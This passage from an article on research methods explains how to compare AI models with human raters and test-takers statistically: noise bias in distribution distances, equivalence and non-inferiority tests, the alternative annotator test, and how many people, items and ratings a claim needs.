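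The table shows the average result for a perfect model when all the answers are equally common in the population.

| Ratings per item | Total variation, two answers | Total variation, four answers | Kullback-Leibler divergence, two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.005 |

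Adding items does not remove this bias. A distance can't be negative, so errors on different items never cancel. With five ratings per item, a perfect model would still score 0.19 across 10,000 items on which people are evenly divided, and that estimate would be very precise. The bias also depends on how much people disagree. If everyone in the population gives the same answer, five ratings match the population exactly and a perfect model scores 0. A perfect model therefore seems to do worse on controversial questions than on ones people agree on.

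The bias can also hide real differences between models. With five ratings per item and an evenly divided population, a model that answers 60-40 has an average distance of 0.19, the same as the perfect model, which answers 50-50. The human share in a sample of five is never between 40% and 60%, so moving the model's probability from 50% to 60% brings it closer to half of the possible samples and the same amount farther from the other half. A model that always gives the same answer has an average distance of 0.5, which is its true distance from the population. But its measured disadvantage against the perfect model shrinks from 0.5 to 0.31, because the perfect model's measured distance is 0.19 instead of 0.

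Small samples also make people seem to agree more than they do. When a population is evenly divided between two answers, samples of five people give, on average, only about 83% of the true entropy, a measure of how evenly answers are spread. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found a related effect in models trained on human answers to a language task with three possible answers. Three ratings per item gave 81% of the possible improvement in Kullback-Leibler divergence but only 51% of the possible improvement in predicting which items people disagreed about. A small panel may be large enough to identify the most common answer but too small to measure how divided people are.

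### Comparing people with people

One remedy is to measure the distance between two groups of people in the same way. Two groups of five from an evenly divided population differ by 0.25 on average. If a model answers each item five times and is also about 0.25 from a group of five people, that distance is no evidence that the model differs from people.

The model and human sample sizes have to match. If researchers use the perfect model's exact probabilities, its average distance from people is 0.19, so it seems closer to people than they are to one another. For the same reason, a perfect model correlates with a person better than another person does. Ying and colleagues therefore advise taking a similar number of answers from the model and from people.

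A human comparison can change how a result is interpreted. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) used language models to classify political speeches by their attitude toward migrants. On detailed labels, the total variation distance was 0.49 between the combined models and human annotators, 0.45 between human annotators, and 0.75 between a randomized baseline and the annotators. The models were therefore almost as close to people as people were to one another, although 0.49 would look like a poor result on its own. On broader categories, the distances were 0.32 for the models and 0.19 between people, so there the models seemed to differ from people.

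The human figures are averages over ten splits of the annotations. If each split divides the annotators in half, the halves are smaller and noisier than the full group used to judge the models. That noise would inflate the measured distance between people, so the figures would understate the models' disadvantage.

### Correcting for the bias

Researchers can also remove the bias mathematically, most easily with the squared distance, the sum of (p − q)² over all answers. With n independent ratings of an item, noise raises this distance by (1 − the sum of the true p²) / n on average. The true shares are unknown, but an unbiased correction uses the observed ones:

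**Corrected squared distance = sum of (p − q)² − (1 − sum of p²) / (n − 1)**

Suppose five people split 3-2 and the model gives each answer a probability of 50%. The raw squared distance is 0.02 and the correction is 0.12, so the corrected value is −0.10. A negative distance is meaningless for a single item, but over many items the positive and negative values average out to zero for a perfect model.

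Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, use the same relationship to express a model's error as a number of people. They had 32 language models label the items in three sets from ChaosNLI, a collection of language questions that each have 100 human ratings. They calculated that the models' combined answers were as close to the human distribution as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen human answers per item would be, for the three sets respectively. They extrapolate that even an unlimited number of similar models would match no more than about four people, because the models share many of their errors.

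Li and colleagues treat the 100 ratings as the target and do not correct for the noise in them. With so many ratings, a correction would raise the highest of the three results only from about 3.8 to 3.9. It would matter much more if there were ten ratings per item.

If Kullback-Leibler divergence is computed with the human distribution first, noise in the human ratings raises every model's score by the same amount on average. The scores themselves are then too high, but the difference between two models is correct on average, even with few ratings. With total variation distance, noise can bias the difference as well, as the tie between the 50-50 and 60-40 models shows.

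For any of these measures, researchers can simulate the score a perfect model would get. They assume the model's probabilities are exactly right, draw as many imaginary ratings per item from them as the real study had, and calculate the distance between those ratings and the probabilities. After thousands of repetitions, they can see whether the real distance is larger than noise alone would produce. If it is not, the model may be perfect, or the study may have too few ratings to reveal the model's errors.

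### Intervals over people and items

A confidence interval for a distance or for error consistency should reflect the choice of both items and people. Researchers can resample items and people separately, as they would for average scores, and recalculate every figure in the comparison for each draw, including the one comparing people with each other.

Resampling adds noise to estimates of distance. Five ratings drawn with replacement from an original five represent the population less accurately than the original five do, so the resampled distances tend to be larger than the measured one. An interval taken directly from them can be too high. Researchers can reduce this problem by estimating how much resampling raises the distance on average and shifting the interval down to compensate.

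Keeping each person's answers linked across items also lets researchers test whether a model's answers are as consistent across items as a person's, which these distances don't measure. Suppose that, in ten similar stories about breaking a promise, half of a population approves every time and the other half disapproves every time. A model that chooses between the two verdicts at random matches the human distribution on every story, so its distance from people is zero. But it would give the same verdict in all ten stories only about once in 500 attempts, while every person does so.

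## Testing whether a model is equivalent to people

An average score, a correlation or a distance can show that a model is close to people, but showing that the two are equivalent requires ruling out every difference large enough to matter. A nonsignificant result does not rule out such differences, even in a fairly large study.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people, most with little biology experience, to two groups. Each person worked alone in a laboratory for eight weeks. All could use the internet, and the 77 in one group could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that model the production of a virus. Four of the 77 did (5.2%), compared with five of the other 76 (6.6%), and the difference was not significant (p =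 0.76).

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI help might cut success by about three-quarters or more than double it. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could be from about 1.6% to 17%. By a standard approximation, a trial of this size would detect a true doubling less than 40% of the time, and one with half as many people less than 25% of the time. The smaller trial would be more likely to find no significant difference, even though its estimate would be less precise.

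Hong and colleagues acknowledge that low completion rates limited the trial's power, so they pooled all five tasks after the fact. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They conclude that the models did not substantially increase completion. This is true of the people in the trial but too strong a claim about novices in general, because neither range excludes a doubling.

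### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption to an ordinary significance test. It assumes that the difference is large, and the data have to show otherwise. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), which compared exam questions written by AI with existing SAT questions, traces the usual procedure to Schuirmann (1987). It has four steps:

1. Choose the equivalence margin, the largest difference that still counts as practically the same.
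2. Test whether the data exclude a true difference at or below the negative margin.
3. Test whether they exclude one at or above the positive margin.
4. Claim equivalence only if both tests are significant at the 5% level.

For each test, researchers divide the distance between the observed difference and the margin by the standard error, then compare the result with a critical value. The table shows this calculation, with a margin of 5 points, for the invented study from the start, in which the model scored 1 point more than the average student. The second column of results is for a hypothetical fifty students with the same average and spread.

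| | Five students | Fifty students |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| Critical value | 2.13 | 1.68 |
| Test against −5 points | 6 / 2.2 = 2.7, passes | 6 / 0.7 = 8.6, passes |
| Test against +5 points | 4 / 2.2 = 1.8, fails | 4 / 0.7 = 5.7, passes |
| 90% interval for the model's lead | −3.7 to +5.7 points | −0.2 to +2.2 points |

Fifty students are enough to show equivalence, but the five are too few, because the model might still be more than 5 points better than the population's average. A larger sample makes this test easier to pass if the model's score really is close to people's, so researchers who hope to find similarity no longer gain from a small study.

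The last row is a shortcut that always gives the same result as the two tests, which is to claim equivalence if the whole 90% interval lies between the margins. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail. The true difference cannot be beyond both margins at once, so the chance of wrongly claiming equivalence is still at most 5%.

Two systems can differ detectably and still be close enough to count as equivalent. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), people rated the sound produced by two AI systems on a five-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229 points, which excluded zero but stayed within the equivalence margin of 0.25. The paper correctly calls the systems equivalent within that margin. With a margin of 0.2, the same ratings would not have shown equivalence.

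### Testing only whether a model is not worse

An employer who wants to replace human raters may not mind if the model is better than they are. That employer needs only the test against the negative margin, which is called a non-inferiority test. The model passes it even with a baseline of five students (p = 0.03). If the students were a random sample, this result would support the claim that the model is less than 5 points worse than the average person on these questions, but not that the two are equivalent.

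For a dangerous ability, the upper limit is the important one. Suppose regulators wanted evidence that AI help does not double novices' success in the laboratory. A one-sided test at the 5% level uses the upper end of the 90% interval, which is about 2.2 for the biology trial. Because this is above 2, the trial fails this test too, despite its p-value of 0.76 and a lower success rate with AI.

A claim that a model is human-like needs both limits, since a model that is much better than people is also unlike them. It also needs a measure other than accuracy, because two systems with the same accuracy can get different questions right. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 comparisons between language models and compressed versions of them. The two versions had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but they got different questions right in 128 of those. Equivalent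 accuracy therefore shows only that a model is human-level. To test whether it is human-like, researchers could apply the same procedure to the difference between human-model and human-human error consistency, with an interval that accounts for the sampling of both people and items.

### Who should set the margin

The margin sets how large an error is acceptable, so the people who would bear the consequences should have the main say in choosing it. A hospital can estimate the harm from 5 more missed diagnoses per 100 patients, whereas a developer has an interest in a wide margin. Conventions based on the spread of the data are a poor substitute for this judgment. The audio study mentions a rule that differences below half a standard deviation do not matter, which would have allowed a margin of 0.44 points. Under that rule, careless ratings widen the margin by increasing the standard deviation,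 although they do not change what listeners care about.

Researchers also need to fix the margin before they see the data, because any result passes if the margin is wide enough. The interval for the five students ends at 5.7 points, so a researcher who saw it first could choose a margin of 6 and report that the model is equivalent to people. Publishing the margin in advance prevents this. Reporting the 90% interval also helps, because it lets readers apply their own margin.

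Few papers seem to state a numerical equivalence margin in advance. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model is equivalent to the original, taken from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation, and none stated one. The audit covers comparisons between models, so it does not show how common the omission is in comparisons with people.

### Forty negotiations and a Bayes factor

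*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had business students negotiate with GPT-5, which had extra prompts to help it track the other side's wishes and plan its moves. In a negotiation over a job offer, each side's score was how much more the deal was worth to it than walking away. Across the 40 completed deals in the main analysis, students averaged 28,388 points and GPT-5 22,682, a difference of 0.19 standard deviations that was not significant (p = 0.27).

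The standard error of that difference is about 0.16 standard deviations, so the 90% interval runs from −0.08 to 0.45. The interval lies within a margin of 0.5, which is conventionally a medium difference, but not within a margin of 0.4 or less. Zhu and colleagues calculate that the study had 80% power to detect a difference of 0.465, and they conclude only that there is "no evidence of a medium-or-larger difference". The interval supports a slightly stronger conclusion, because it is evidence against a difference of 0.5.

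In this game, however, a medium difference is very large. Half a standard deviation is about 15,300 points, or 30% of the average total that the two sides shared. The students' average share was 53.8%, with a 90% interval of roughly 46% to 61%. In a separate negotiation over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3%, and the paper reports that it outperformed the students. The students' lead in the job negotiation could be that large, so we can't conclude from it that the two sides are practically equal.

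Zhu and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of 3.1 in favor of parity. This means the data are 3.1 times as probable if the true difference is exactly zero as they are under an alternative hypothesis that allows many possible differences. The factor depends on how widely the alternative's probability is spread over those differences. The reported figure matches the result of using a common default, which puts half the probability on differences larger than 0.71 standard deviations. If zero and this alternative were equally likely beforehand, a factor of 3.1 would raise the probability of zero from 50% to 76%.

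| Question about the job negotiation | Answer from the 40 deals |
|---|---|
| Is the difference smaller than 0.5 standard deviations? | Yes, at the 5% level |
| Is it smaller than 0.3? | Not shown |
| Is zero more likely than a difference from the default spread? | Yes, by a factor of 3.1 |
| Is zero more likely if half the spread is below 0.2? | Barely, by a factor of about 1.4 |

The Bayes factor of 3.1 is mostly evidence against large differences, which the interval already excludes. The data are about twice as likely under a difference of 0.19, the observed value, as under a difference of zero. A Bayes factor can provide evidence for exact equality, which a p-value cannot, but it does not show that the difference is too small to matter. The interval and a justified margin are more useful for showing that.

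### The alternative annotator test

Equivalence tests can also use raters' judgments when there is no answer key. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide whether a language model may replace human raters. It can work with two raters, but Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three, and they find that 50 to 100 items are usually enough. The test takes each rater in turn:

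1. Leave the rater out.
2. For every item, measure how well the model's answer fits the remaining raters' answers, and how well the left-out rater's answer fits them. For labels, the measure is the share of remaining raters who agree. For numbers, it is the typical distance from their ratings.
3. Calculate the model's advantage probability, the share of items on which it fits at least as well as the rater. Calculate the rater's in the same way, so that ties count for both.
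4. Test whether the model's advantage probability is higher than the rater's minus an allowance. The model "wins" against the rater if the result is significant after a correction for testing several raters.

The winning rate is the share of raters the model beats, and the model passes if this rate is at least half. With three raters, it has to beat two.

The allowance exists because a model is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose that on 100 items the model and a rater tie 60 times, the rater fits better 22 times and the model fits better 18 times. Ties count for both, so the advantage probabilities are 0.82 for the rater and 0.78 for the model. With an allowance of 0.2, the gap of 0.04 is 2.5 standard errors below the limit and the model wins. With an allowance of 0.1, the gap is only 0.9 standard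 errors below the limit and the model does not win. A "win" therefore means that the model is not much worse than the rater, and in this example the model can win even though it fits worse more often than better.

In an analysis of four models on ten datasets, whether a model passed depended largely on the size of the allowance. With an allowance above 0.3, every model passed on nearly every dataset, and with one below 0.05, every model failed on all but one dataset. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that researchers can justify, and they recommend smaller allowances when raters agree poorly. Their suggested allowances are still largest for comparisons with experts, because experts cost the most to hire, although mistakes may also do the most harm there.

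### What passing the test shows

The significance test treats the items as a random sample and the raters as fixed. It tests how the model would compare with the same raters on new items, and adding items makes the result more precise. Only the winning rate provides evidence about other raters, and with three raters that evidence is weak. Suppose a model would win against only 30% of all possible raters. If the outcomes were independent, it would still win against at least two of three about 22% of the time. With 13 raters, it would reach the required seven wins about 6% of the time.

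A model can also pass without being human-like. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible model under their test gives the majority label or the average rating on every item. This model has an advantage probability of 1, since a predictor of the average fits the group better than a single member does. It would pass even on jokes like the earlier example, which half of people rate 1 out of 5 and the other half rate 5. With two raters of each kind, a model that always answers 3 is 2 points from everyone, while each rater is typically 3.3 points from the other three, so the model does better than all four.

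This is acceptable if the aim is to collect one good label per item. Calderon and colleagues say subjective tasks need other methods, and suggest modifications that give minority opinions more weight.

### Whether noisy raters make it easier to pass

Weak raters are easier to beat, but they also make every comparison less precise. A simple case shows which effect matters more. Suppose there are three raters and two possible labels, and everyone makes independent errors. People are right with probability a and the model with probability b. The model and the left-out rater get different scores only when they give different labels and the other two raters agree, which leads to:

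**Rater's advantage − model's advantage = (a − b) × (2a − 1)**

The second factor shrinks as people become less accurate. In the table, the model is always 10 points less accurate than people, and the kappa values are for two equally common labels.

| People's accuracy | Model's accuracy | Kappa between raters | Gap in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.36 | 0.06 |
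| 70% | 60% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The model in the last row answers at random, as if by coin toss. With 100 items and an allowance of 0.2, it would usually pass. With an allowance of 0.1, it would usually fail at 100 items, but only because the data are too noisy, and it would often pass with a few hundred items. Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could choose weak raters on purpose, and they ask every paper to report agreement between the raters.

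Taking the margin from human variation can make this problem worse. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) replaces one rater at a time with a model and tests whether Krippendorff's alpha stays the same. The margin is the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people, multiplied by a fraction that the researchers choose. Basing the margin on human variation is reasonable, because a model need not resemble people more closely than people resemble one another.

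But part of the difference between two groups is sampling error. If both groups have the same true alpha and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02, they will differ by about 0.023 on average. If the standard error is 0.04, the average difference is 0.045, and the margin is twice as wide only because there is less data. Normally the test's standard error would grow too, making the test harder to pass. He and colleagues, however, calculate that standard error from the number of times the computer resampled the data, which researchers can increase as much as they like. On one of their two datasets, p-values tended to fall as the number of resamples rose from 50 to 500.

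GPT-4o mini passed on that dataset of movie ratings, where alpha was 0.199 with or without it. It failed on a dataset about the truth of political statements (p = 0.155), although alpha was 0.098 for people alone and 0.100 with the model. When He and colleagues replaced a rater with random labels, alpha on the political statements fell only to 0.090. The random labels also failed, but their p-value of 0.092 was closer to passing than the model's. Replacing one person in a group of 43 changes alpha very little, and these raters had little agreement to lose.

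The newer *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all three who wrote the alternative annotator test, avoids some of these problems. It draws a small panel of human labels for each item, replaces one label with the model's, and tests whether alpha falls by more than a margin. It does not require the same people to rate every item. By default, the margin is a tenth of the disagreement among people, defined as 1 minus their alpha, so it is 0.02 if their alpha is 0.8 and 0.08 if it is 0.2.

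Noisier raters still get a wider margin, but the rule now limits how much of their agreement a model can remove. With three labels per item, replacing a human label with a random one reduces alpha to about a third of its value. If people's alpha is 0.2, it falls by 0.13 and the random labels fail. They could pass if people's alpha is 0.1, because the loss of 0.07 is within the margin of 0.09. Omar and colleagues exclude that case by recommending the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

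In experiments with 18 models and 20 datasets, 47% of the combinations passed when each model used its best prompting method. The test checks only that the model is not worse, because a model that raises agreement would fail a test of equivalence. This suits researchers who want to replace raters, but a model that makes a panel agree more than people do is not human-like. The test also does not account for who gave each label, so its result does not reflect how much a few active raters might affect the data.

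### How many raters a model is worth

Whether a model passes an equivalence test depends on the margin, and some researchers may prefer a measure that doesn't need one. Resnick and colleagues propose rater equivalence, the smallest number of people whose combined judgment scores as well as the model. The calculation uses the available labels to simulate panels of different sizes, combines each panel's labels into one answer per item, and scores those answers against further raters. The model's rater equivalence is the panel size at which the curve of panel scores reaches the model's score. In one example from the paper, the rater equivalence is 1.96, so the model is better than one rater and very slightly worse than two.

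The number of people a model appears to be worth depends on how their labels are combined. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, with independent errors, and a model is right 80% of the time. A majority vote is right 78% of the time with three people and 84% with five, so the model is worth between three and five people. If one label were instead chosen at random from each panel, panels of any size would be right 70% of the time, and the model would seem to be worth more than any number of people. Resnick and colleagues avoid exaggerating the model's worth in this way by providing the best method of combining labels for one common scoring rule.

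Even with a good method, the number of people a model is equivalent to depends on how noisy individual raters are, as it did for SCRIBE. If people were right 75% of the time, a panel of three would beat the same model. If they were right only 60% of the time, matching it would take 17 people. The calculation also ignores who gave each label and treats it as a draw from everyone's opinions about that item. A model equivalent to 17 people may therefore predict the majority's answers very well and still never give the answers that a consistent minority would.

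## How many people, items and ratings a claim needs

The sample size a comparison needs depends on the claim. Three experts are enough to show that a model that scores 90% beats experts who average about 35%, but fifty may be too few to show that a model matches people. Before choosing a sample size, researchers have to decide how large a gap would matter and whether the claim extends to other people, other items or both.

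### People needed for a claim about average scores

In the simplest case, the model's score hardly varies between runs, the items are fixed and only the human average is uncertain. Its standard error is the standard deviation between people divided by √n, where n is the number of people. If d is the gap that matters, in standard deviations between people, then d is d × √n standard errors wide. Setting that equal to the number of standard errors a claim requires, and solving for n, gives these sample sizes for 80% power:

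| Aim | Standard errors required | People needed | d = 0.5 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the human average to within d | 1.96 | 3.84/d² | 16 | 97 | 385 |
| Detect a true difference of d | 1.96 + 0.84 | 7.85/d² | 32 | 197 | 785 |
| Show that the model is less than d worse, if the two are equal | 1.64 + 0.84 | 6.18/d² | 25 | 155 | 619 |
| Show equivalence within d, if the two are equal | 1.64 + 1.28 | 8.56/d² | 35 | 215 | 857 |

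The 1.96 and 1.64 are the thresholds for two-sided and one-sided tests, respectively, at the 5% level. The 0.84 sets power at 80%, which means 20% of studies fail. An equivalence test can fail on either side, so each side may fail in only 10% of studies, which raises 0.84 to 1.28. The first row gives the width of a 95% confidence interval, which does not depend on power.

Showing equivalence within a given margin takes only slightly more people than detecting a difference of that size. Equivalence claims need large samples mainly because the margin is usually narrow.

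*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) gives sample sizes for comparing two groups: 69 people per group for a margin of 0.5, 429 for 0.2 and 1,713 for 0.1. These are twice the numbers above because both averages are uncertain. They apply when a study compares people with an equal number of model runs and the runs vary as much as the people do.

All these figures assume a random sample and a known standard deviation. Estimating the standard deviation from the sample adds only one or two people to the number required. A wrong guess before the study matters much more, because the number required grows with the square of the standard deviation. For example, a standard deviation of 12 points in a pilot study of five people is compatible with a true value from 7 to 34, so detecting a 5-point gap could take fewer than 20 people or more than 350.

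A stricter significance level also raises the number of people needed. In their study of strategic games, Sohail and colleagues compared each group's results against three kinds of opponent and lowered the one-sided significance level to 1.7% to allow for the three tests. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation then required 38 people, even though each person served as their own comparison.

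A claim that a model is better than 95% of experts needs a random panel of at least 59 experts, even if the model beats them all. A model that was better than exactly 95% of experts would beat all n members of a random panel with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. The minimum is 29 experts for a claim about 90% and 299 for a claim about 99%.

### When the true difference is not zero

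The equivalence figures assume that the model and the average person are exactly equal, which is rarely likely. A small true difference uses up part of the margin. Shieh (2016), in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, gives an approximation that becomes, for a model with a known score:

**People needed = 6.18 / (margin − true difference)²**

Both quantities are in standard deviations. The formula is accurate when the true difference is at least a third of the margin. When the difference is smaller, a few studies also fail at the opposite margin, and the figures in the table account for these failures. The table assumes a margin of 5 points and a standard deviation of 12.

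| True difference | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 50 |
| 1 point | 59 |
| 2 points | 99 |
| 3 points | 223 |
| 4 points | 891 |

If the true difference is 5 points or more, the test wrongly declares equivalence at most 5% of the time, however large the sample. Planning for a true difference of zero is therefore the most favorable assumption. Planning for a difference of about 40% of the margin is much safer, but it doubles the required sample.

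### Raters needed per item

When people rate items instead of taking a test, the study also needs enough raters for each item. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the number for any target reliability of the average rating. For example, with an ICC of 0.4 and a target of 0.8, each item needs 0.8 × 0.6 / (0.4 × 0.2) = 6 raters.

| Target reliability | Noise ceiling | ICC 0.2 | ICC 0.4 | ICC 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
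| 0.70 | 0.84 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 16 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 36 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | 76 | 29 | 13 |

The usual three raters give a reliability of 0.8 only if individual ratings are quite reliable. In the ratings of words by Kolling and colleagues, the ICC was between 0.24 and 0.40, so three raters would have given a reliability of only 0.49 to 0.67.

The formula applies to averages. Estimating how people's answers are distributed takes more raters than estimating their average. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examined polarization, or how far raters split into opposing camps. Its estimates became steadier with more raters but improved little beyond about 20 per item, and some variability remained however many raters there were.

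### Dividing a fixed budget between items and ratings

A team that can pay for 2,500 ratings could collect one rating for each of 2,500 items or 100 ratings for each of 25 items. Published advice on this choice seems to conflict.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated comparisons of two models with human ratings. They fitted their simulation to seven real datasets, including tweets rated for offensiveness and comments rated for toxicity, both with five ratings per item. Model A drew its answers from the same distribution as people, and model B from a distorted version of it. Five to ten ratings per item were often too few to tell the models apart. With 1,000 items, finding a significant difference in average error required at least 25 ratings per item. For a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 ratings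 per item on fewer items could improve the result.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, recommend one rating per item. They had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English-German and 13 English-Chinese translation systems, with three translators for each of 181 documents. By sampling from nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages, they simulated many smaller studies. They measured how often all the significant differences in one study had the same direction in a repeat. Results were consistently more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings each for half as many documents.

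The conflict arises mainly because the two teams measured different things. Riley and colleagues ranked systems by average quality. Apart from lasting differences between raters, the error in such an average comes from two terms of the earlier variance formula, the items and the remainder. The remainder averages out over all the ratings, so for a fixed budget it stays the same however the team divides them. The item term averages out only over the items, so it shrinks as the team adds items. One rating per item is therefore always best for an average, provided that extra items cost nothing. Individual ratings can be very noisy without doing much harm to the average, because the noise averages out across items. Two translators ranked the systems quite differently on a single document (Kendall's tau averaged 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese), but their rankings agreed more closely across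 all the documents they shared (0.69 and 0.85).

Homan and colleagues measured how far each model's answer was from the human average on every item. As with distances between distributions, noise in the human average makes even a perfect model look wrong, and adding items does not remove that bias. Suppose people's ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 1 point. One model always gives the true average, and another is always 0.3 points too high. The table shows the difference between their measured errors with a total of 2,500 ratings.

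| Ratings per item | Items | Measured difference in error | The same in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 0.08 points | 6.6 |
| 25 | 100 | 0.15 points | 7.6 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.22 points | 9.4 |

With five ratings, noise hides almost three-quarters of the true difference of 0.3. Collecting more ratings per item makes the difference easier to detect, and this gain outweighs the loss from using fewer items. But the gain is larger only because the second model makes the same mistake on every item. If it were wrong on one kind of item and right on the rest, 25 items might include too few of that kind to detect the mistake.

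The number of items and ratings needed also depends on the metric. Homan and colleagues counted "wins", the items on which model A was closer to people than model B. This count ignores small changes in the errors. If B's error is 0.12, A wins whether its own error is 0.10 or 0.11. Extra ratings therefore improve this measure less, and extra items improve it more.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the simulation to categorical answers, using five sets of human labels. Model B's answers were a mix of 70% human-like answers and 30% noise. The table shows the smallest budget at which the difference between the models became significant, and the number of ratings per item that gave the lowest p-value at that budget. The last column is the budget divided by the number of ratings per item. Each job tweet had five raters, who answered several questions.

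| Dataset | Accuracy: budget | Ratings per item | Total variation distance: budget | Ratings per item | Items this leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 | About 8 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 | About 6 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 | About 7 |
| Job tweets, point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 | About 6 |
| Job tweets, job changes | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 | 1 |

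For accuracy against the most common label, one or two ratings per item were best in four of the five datasets. For total variation distance, which compares whole distributions, the best number was between 40 and 240. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), by two of the researchers, compares the choice to judging a restaurant. A thousand people who each try one meal give a good overall impression, while 20 people who all try the same 50 meals reveal more about particular dishes.

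The paper concludes that a budget of at most 1,000 ratings, with more than ten per item, can account for human disagreement. This is risky advice for most studies because it can leave them with very few items, as the last column shows. Few readers would accept a claim about toxic comments based on eight comments, or a claim about job tweets based on one. The simulation works with so few items because it adds the same proportion of noise to model B on every item. Real models fail on some kinds of item and not on others, so a study needs enough items to find those failures.

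The budgets are also rough. Reaching a p-value of 0.05 in a simulation does not guarantee 80% power. For accuracy on DICES, *Forest vs Tree* gives a budget of 1,000, but a later study by the same group needed 5,000. The later study used the actual ratings instead of a fitted distribution. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge they have not checked their results on newly collected data.

Accuracy also favored single ratings because every extra human rating in these simulations comes with an extra answer from each model. A model's most common answer counts as its label, and taking the most common of 100 answers hides much of model B's added noise, so the two models become harder to tell apart. Extra ratings would not have this drawback in a study where each model answers only once.

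Riley and colleagues also compared only one and two ratings per item, from trained experts, while Homan and colleagues simulated up to several hundred from a much less consistent public. Each result holds for its own purpose. A study of average quality should use its budget for more items, while one that compares a model with the spread of opinion on each item needs many ratings per item. Li and colleagues make a similar point, citing work by Dorner and Hardt in which adding items worked better than repeating labels for some comparisons with two possible outcomes, given a large enough budget.

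New items are not always free. If writing one costs money, the best number of ratings per item for an average is:

**Ratings per item = √((cost of an item / cost of a rating) × V(remainder) / V(items))**

If an item costs $10 to write and a rating costs 50 cents, the variances from the earlier right-or-wrong example (0.1056 and 0.04) give a result of about seven ratings per item.

When people take the test themselves, differences between them usually contribute most to the standard error, so spreading a fixed number of answers over more people gives a more precise average. In the same example, five people who each answer 500 items give a standard error of 5.5 points. Collecting the same 2,500 answers from 50 people, each given a different selection of 50 items, would reduce it to 2.0 points, and using 250 people with ten items each would reduce it to 1.3. However, ten answers provide little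 information about any one person, so this design suits averages but not percentiles or comparisons of individual error patterns.

### Calculating power by simulation

Formulas become awkward when a study samples both people and items, or when people answer different numbers of questions. Card and colleagues recommend simulating the planned study on a computer. For a comparison of people with a model, the procedure is:

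1. Choose the statistical test and the smallest gap that would matter.
2. Assume values for how much people vary, how much items vary, how much the gap varies from item to item, and how much random error there is.
3. Draw imaginary people and items with those properties, and generate every answer, with the chosen gap built in.
4. Run the test on the imaginary data, and record whether it finds a significant gap in the right direction.
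5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 thousands of times. The share of significant results is the power.
6. Change the number of people or items until the power is high enough, then check how much it falls under less favorable assumptions.

For an equivalence test, step 3 uses a gap of zero or a small gap, and step 4 records whether the 90% interval lies within the margins. Too few repetitions make the power estimate noisy. An estimated power of 80% has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points with 200 repetitions, the number Card and colleagues used for each setting, and less than 1 point with 2,000.

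Suppose people average 80% on a test and a model truly scores 85%. The standard deviation is 12 points across people and 20 points for item difficulty. The model answers the same items as the people, and the correlation between how easy an item is for people and whether the model gets it right is 0.5. The table gives the power to detect the 5-point gap if the claim covers other people and items of the same kind. The figures come from the variance formula, and a long simulation would give nearly the same ones.

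| People | 100 items | 500 items | 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 20% | 22% |
| 50 | 29% | 62% | 77% |
| 100 | 32% | 77% | 95% |
| 200 | 34% | 87% | Over 99% |

Increasing the number of items twentyfold hardly raises power when there are ten people. Increasing the number of people twentyfold with 100 items helps only a little more, and power would reach only about 36% even with an unlimited number of people. The most efficient designs increase both people and items.

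Power depends on the scope of the claim as well as the size of the sample. With 50 people and 100 questions, power is about 80% if the claim covers only those questions, but 29% if it covers questions in general. Showing equivalence is harder still. Even if the model and the average person were equal, a study with 100 people and 500 questions would have less than a two-thirds chance of confirming that their scores are within 5 points of each other.

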